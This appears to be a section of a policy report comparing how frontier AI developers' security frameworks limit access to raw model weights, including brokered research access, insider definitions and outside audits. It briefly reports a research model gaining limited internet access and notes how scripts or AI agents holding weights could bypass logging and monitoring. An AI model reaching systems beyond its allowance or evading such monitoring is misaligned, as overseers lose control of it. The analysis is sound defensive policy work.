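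In the frameworks described below, none of those seven companies promises to run research without raw-weight access. The closest wording appears in a non-binding plan from Anthropic, a set of levels that Google has since replaced, and a European code of practice. Many measures in these documents describe what a company already does or hopes to do, so reading them as promises overstates the company's commitments.

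### Google DeepMind's levels of 2024

In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out five levels of protection for weights and gave a rough RAND equivalent for the upper four.

| Level | Who could still reach the weights | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone allowed by ordinary company access controls | |
| 1 | Fewer people, for the most valuable models | SL3 |
| 2 | Core researchers acting alone, and others with a business reason | SL3 to SL4 |
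| 3 | Developers at hardened, closely logged workstations | SL4 |
| 4 | Generally no human | SL5 |

At level 2, Google would change its machine-learning platforms to end unilateral access "outside the core research team". Unilateral access means that one person can read the weights without anyone else's agreement. The core team is exempt and includes many of the people whose experiments load the weights, so a core researcher could run the honesty experiment as before.

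Level 3 would protect researchers' accounts and computers from hijacking, but it wouldn't change what a script can do on the cluster once the script has the weights in memory.

Level 4 would end most raw-weight access. The weights would be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", so a second person's approval would no longer be enough. Google paired this with confidential computing on its TPU chips, a minimal amount of trusted code, and dedicated machines for training and serving the most valuable models. Read literally, though, the rule restricts only human access, so a research program could load the weights as long as no human saw them. The only obstacle would be the requirement to keep the trusted code small.

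Google didn't promise to reach any of these levels. It described them as measures that "may be applied", called the framework exploratory, and did not yet recommend a security level for each dangerous capability.

### What replaced the levels

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) announced the second version of the framework. That version recommended a security level for each capability threshold, with especially high levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

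By September 2025, the levels had changed meaning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, uses RAND's level numbers and its security goals for each level, but not the concrete measures that RAND lists as benchmarks. A company that follows RAND's goals for SL3 therefore commits to stopping certain attackers but chooses its own means. Version 3.0 also introduced "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" as an example of a security measure. This covers the interfaces through which software uses unreleased weights. It is the only mention of interfaces in Google's security approach, and Google doesn't explain what a hardened interface would block.

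Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the phrase and recommends these levels:

| When a model | Recommended level | Extra measures the level may include |
|---|---|---|
| Could add to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Insider-risk teams, background checks, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, round-the-clock incident response |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | Measures against unilateral access and data theft |
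| Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | Measures to isolate the weights, stronger data-centre security |

The old levels 2 and 4 appear here as two footnotes, one about preventing unilateral access and one about isolating weights. The new wording improves on the old by tying each measure to a level with a defined trigger and by not exempting the core research team. But it is much less specific, and both footnotes list measures that the level "may include". Brokered access also requires more than preventing unilateral access, since two researchers who agree can still give a script the weights.

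The triggers come late, because Google recommends isolating the weights once AI can already do the work of its research teams, while Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, expect isolation at the highest level to take years to prepare. The SL3 trigger has apparently not been met. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. If Google applies that finding to the threshold, SL2+ remains the highest level it recommends for its current models. SL2+ does address insiders, but its background checks are for people with sensitive access, so it assumes that some people will have that access.

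Google also lets a model go ahead without the recommended level of security if it judges the model's security adequate on other grounds, for example because it is as good as that of similar models elsewhere. Google argues that strong security does society little good unless all leading developers adopt it. That is a reasonable point about stolen capabilities, but the exception means that a competitor's weak security can justify weaker security at Google.

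### Anthropic's plan for research tools

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of security measures it planned for ASL-3, its stronger tier of protection, including "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". This is the clearest statement any of these companies has made in favour of brokered access for its own researchers. User-friendliness matters because researchers who find a service awkward will ask for exceptions.

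Anthropic introduced the list as a non-binding description of future plans. It said many of the measures were already in place but did not say which ones. Another item was to use approval by several people to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and the company has since reported adopting two-party approval.

The tooling is harder to trace. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable security controls, and none of them concerns researchers' tools. Anthropic describes these controls:

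- a second employee's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations;
- limits on outgoing bandwidth, a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and separation between networks of different sensitivity;
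- a list of the only programs that may run on employees' devices, and central monitoring that looks for anomalies.

The first group of controls determines who gets access. A researcher with an approved request passes all five, and the script then loads the checkpoint as usual. The second group limits where a copy can go. The storage rule prevents a script from writing the weights to a private bucket elsewhere in the cloud, though it could presumably still write them to a project folder inside the perimeter. In the third group, the list of approved programs applies to employees' devices but not to cluster jobs, so detecting a script that misuses the weights is left to monitoring.

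These descriptions of current practice show a serious programme, but they don't show whether an ordinary fine-tuning job holds the weights. Anthropic may have built the planned tools, dropped them, or decided they weren't notable enough to list.

According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls, but caveats on six of them, which the report doesn't identify, were removed from the public version. Anthropic also gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences do, and closing legitimate routes to the models makes theft relatively more attractive. The third reason also applies to brokered access, because insiders determined to misuse a model have more reason to try to steal the weights if they can't misuse it through logged services.

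### Which insiders count

Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. On 14 May, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change a minor footnote revision. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections later that month.

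The change matters because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic counts anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them, even if they have no special training in theft.

Another passage in the same report mentions only persistent access. A researcher who asks for the weights one job at a time is out of scope under the broader definition, but might not be under this narrower passage.

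Being out of scope means that Anthropic doesn't claim its protections would prevent a theft by such a person. Anthropic says that stopping one would require more investment than it has made so far and, according to ai.rud.is, adds that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. This doesn't mean that Anthropic would ignore such a theft, and two-party approval still makes an insider's theft harder.

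Under this definition, Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop a researcher whose scripts load checkpoints. It does claim that ASL-3 would stop a researcher who can only send requests to a training service, as long as "access" means being able to log in to the machines or run code on them. If sending a request counted as access, every Claude customer would be a sophisticated insider. So if Anthropic moved 500 researchers from raw-weight access to brokered access, its existing promise would cover 500 more people without rewording the policy.

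The same definition is behind a dispute about cloud partners, whose machines run Anthropic's models. In the LessWrong argument over whether Anthropic was meeting its security commitments, Anthropic's Jason Clinton doubted that thousands of people at its partners have authorised access to the weights. A critic replied that the definition refers to access to systems that process the weights, not permission to read them. Almost nobody at a cloud provider has that permission, but its technicians and administrators may have physical or digital access to the machines.

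If a partner's employees count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic can meet its standard without being able to stop them, and the standard leaves out a potentially large group of people whom Anthropic doesn't employ. If they don't count, they are outsiders, and a plot among them to take the weights looks like corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to resist. The critic remained unconvinced but not certain. The published wording favours the critic's reading, since it refers to systems and not to permission to read the weights. Anthropic could settle the matter by stating whether partners' staff count as insiders.

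### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's 2025 policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

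The strictest language about insiders is in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Once AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would not become much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security of about SL4, along with internal compartments, controls or monitoring that bind everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Removing raw-weight access from most jobs would be an obvious part of such an argument, though the recommendation doesn't mention it. Anthropic says that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

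Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI-development activities and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The plan doesn't rule out raw-weight access, but logging everything is hard to achieve without brokered access, because a script with its own copy of the model can bypass the logs.

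Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for every model that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. It may change specific measures as long as the replacements are at least as robust. This is the closest the current policy comes to a firm promise about weights, and it still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

More ambitious work, such as the mock research environment, is in a separate roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress. The grading has had some substance, since Anthropic has published a postponed deadline and its doubts about isolated networks.

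### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security to how dangerous a model is. For models rated High, it calls for layered defences, regular checks by outside auditors, and least privilege on the systems that train, develop and deploy models. Least privilege means each person and program gets only the access its task requires. If OpenAI rated a model Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

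Least privilege could support brokered access, because the honesty experiment only needs to run the model, not read its weights. But the principle leaves OpenAI to decide what a task requires. If a researcher's only tool is a script that loads a checkpoint, the task requires the checkpoint, and giving the researcher access to it satisfies the principle. The developer has to build the brokered service before least privilege can do much to limit access to the weights.

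OpenAI's 2024 post on research infrastructure describes a practice, not a commitment, and under that practice an approved job still held the weights.

Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concerns a different danger, that a running model will reach systems it shouldn't. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Under all these measures, a job can still hold a full copy of the weights, although the lack of internet access makes that copy harder to move out.

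### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of the other large American developers are mostly less detailed, and where they do restrict access, they tend to exempt research.

Meta's framework limits access to a model it rates high-risk to a core research team. If it rates a model critical-risk, development would stop and only a small number of experts would have access. Microsoft's framework restricts the weights of its most capable high-risk models to core research and to safety and security teams. Both rules would remove access for many people who don't need the weights, but would leave the researchers with access to the raw weights, as Google's level 2 did.

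Microsoft goes further for models it rates critical. It expects that in the future these would probably need hardened, tamper-resistant workstations and a physical limit on bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world. Google's old level 3 also included such workstations, and the limit resembles the bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft. Microsoft says that security practice needs more work before it could protect critical models.

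Amazon says its training and inference machines use its Nitro system, which isolates workloads in hardware, and that its computing clusters run in isolated virtual networks. This isolation separates Amazon's models from other customers and from much of the cloud's own staff, but a researcher's script inside the network could still load a checkpoint. Amazon is stricter with customers, who can fine-tune its Nova models but never receive the weights.

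xAI's framework states a result. The company says its information security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. That is a stronger claim than a list of controls would be, but it gives outsiders no measure to look for.

### RAND, Europe and California

RAND's non-binding advice in 2024 came closer to brokered access than any company's framework has. It recommended that developers centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorised to access them, and harden the interfaces to the model against theft. A training or inference service does all three. RAND also recommended insider threat programmes and confidential computing.

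The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns similar ideas into commitments for the companies that sign it. Signatories have to name the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders. For unreleased weights, the code calls for a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption in storage and in transit, and decryption only into temporary memory.

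A separate part of the code, on interfaces, says signatories should give access to the weights only to software and people that need it, and audit those permissions at least every six months. They should review the software that has access for possible leaks and harden it, for example by limiting how fast it can return data. They should also limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that are not hardened. Google probably took its phrase about hardening interface access from the code, since the wording is almost identical and appeared in Google's framework two months after the code.

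This part of the code is the closest of the texts described here to a rule in favour of brokered access. A developer that followed it fully would run most software against the weights through reviewed interfaces with limits on output. It stops short of banning raw-weight research, because it allows some people to keep unhardened access, without specifying how many. A signatory can also replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aim. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

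California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. It must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. A developer must therefore address insiders even if its voluntary policy does not. Anthropic covers the law's requirements in a separate compliance document.

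The law doesn't require any particular practice, and a research job with an approved request can load a checkpoint without making an unauthorised transfer. The law may even discourage precise promises, because a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised that no research job would ever load the weights, a single exception during a failed training run would break its framework. A promise of "appropriate access controls" would leave room for that exception.

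### Who can check

Most outside review of these companies covers their documents or their models' behaviour, and not who can read the weights.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, judged the latest version of Google's framework an improvement overall, mainly because of SL2+ and new lower thresholds for some risks. But it found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google tests its own security infrastructure through penetration tests and other assessments but hasn't committed to publishing the results. In the October report on Gemini 4 Argon, the chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings for training, filters, monitoring, control of AI agents and trusted access, but none for the security of the weights.

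Anthropic has given outsiders more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. The review covered misaligned models, so it isn't evidence about whether the ten weight controls work.

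A METR staff member also spent three weeks earlier in the year trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to ai.rud.is, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Testing a working system in this way is more informative than reviewing a report. A similar exercise for weights would give an outside tester an ordinary researcher's account and test how far a script could get.

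Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In Europe, signatories of the code must give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so the office can read more than the public can. In California, the attorney general enforces the law. The public does not learn from either arrangement how many jobs can read the weights.

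### The commitments side by side

| Document | Who may read the weights | Interfaces | Research | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | From core researchers at level 2 to generally no human at level 4 | Hardened workstations at level 3 | Core team exempt at level 2 | None specified |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No group named; limits on acting alone may start at SL3 | Hardening named as an example | Not singled out | Internal governance; outside experts where Google sees fit |
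| Anthropic, 2024 plan | People with temporary, approved access | Tools without direct access to weights | Yes, as a non-binding plan | Outside red teams and penetration testers, also as a non-binding plan |
| Anthropic, February 2026 controls | Staff with a second person's approval | Not among the ten controls | Not singled out | Some details redacted |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Those whose task requires it | No specific rule for research | Within least privilege | Outside auditors |
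| Meta, 2025 | Core research team or a few experts | No specific rule | Exempt | None specified |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Core research, safety and security teams | Workstations and bandwidth limits, for future critical models | Exempt | Outside testers where appropriate |
| RAND, 2024 | As few people as possible | Hardening recommended | Covered by the general advice | Outside testers recommended |
| EU code, 2025 | Software and people that need it | Review, hardening and limits on output | Covered by the general rule | AI Office |
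| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Attorney general |

The table has no column for jobs because the documents mostly set rules for people. A job credential opens a checkpoint, and an AI agent can use one without a hardware key, an approved laptop or a background check of its own. Google's 2024 wording is the extreme case because it covers only humans, so an agent could read the weights without violating it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for internal compartments that apply to AI systems, but they don't specify whether those compartments would keep the weights out of an agent's reach.

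Derived weights also get little attention. Google treats two checkpoints as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. This definition would cover merged checkpoints and full fine-tunes, but it doesn't clearly include distilled copies, which come from a separate run.

No company publishes how many people and jobs read frontier weights in a month, what share of research runs through a service, or how many exceptions are open. These figures would show how much has changed, and a developer could publish them without revealing anything useful to a thief. They would also be much easier to check than a promise to apply appropriate controls.
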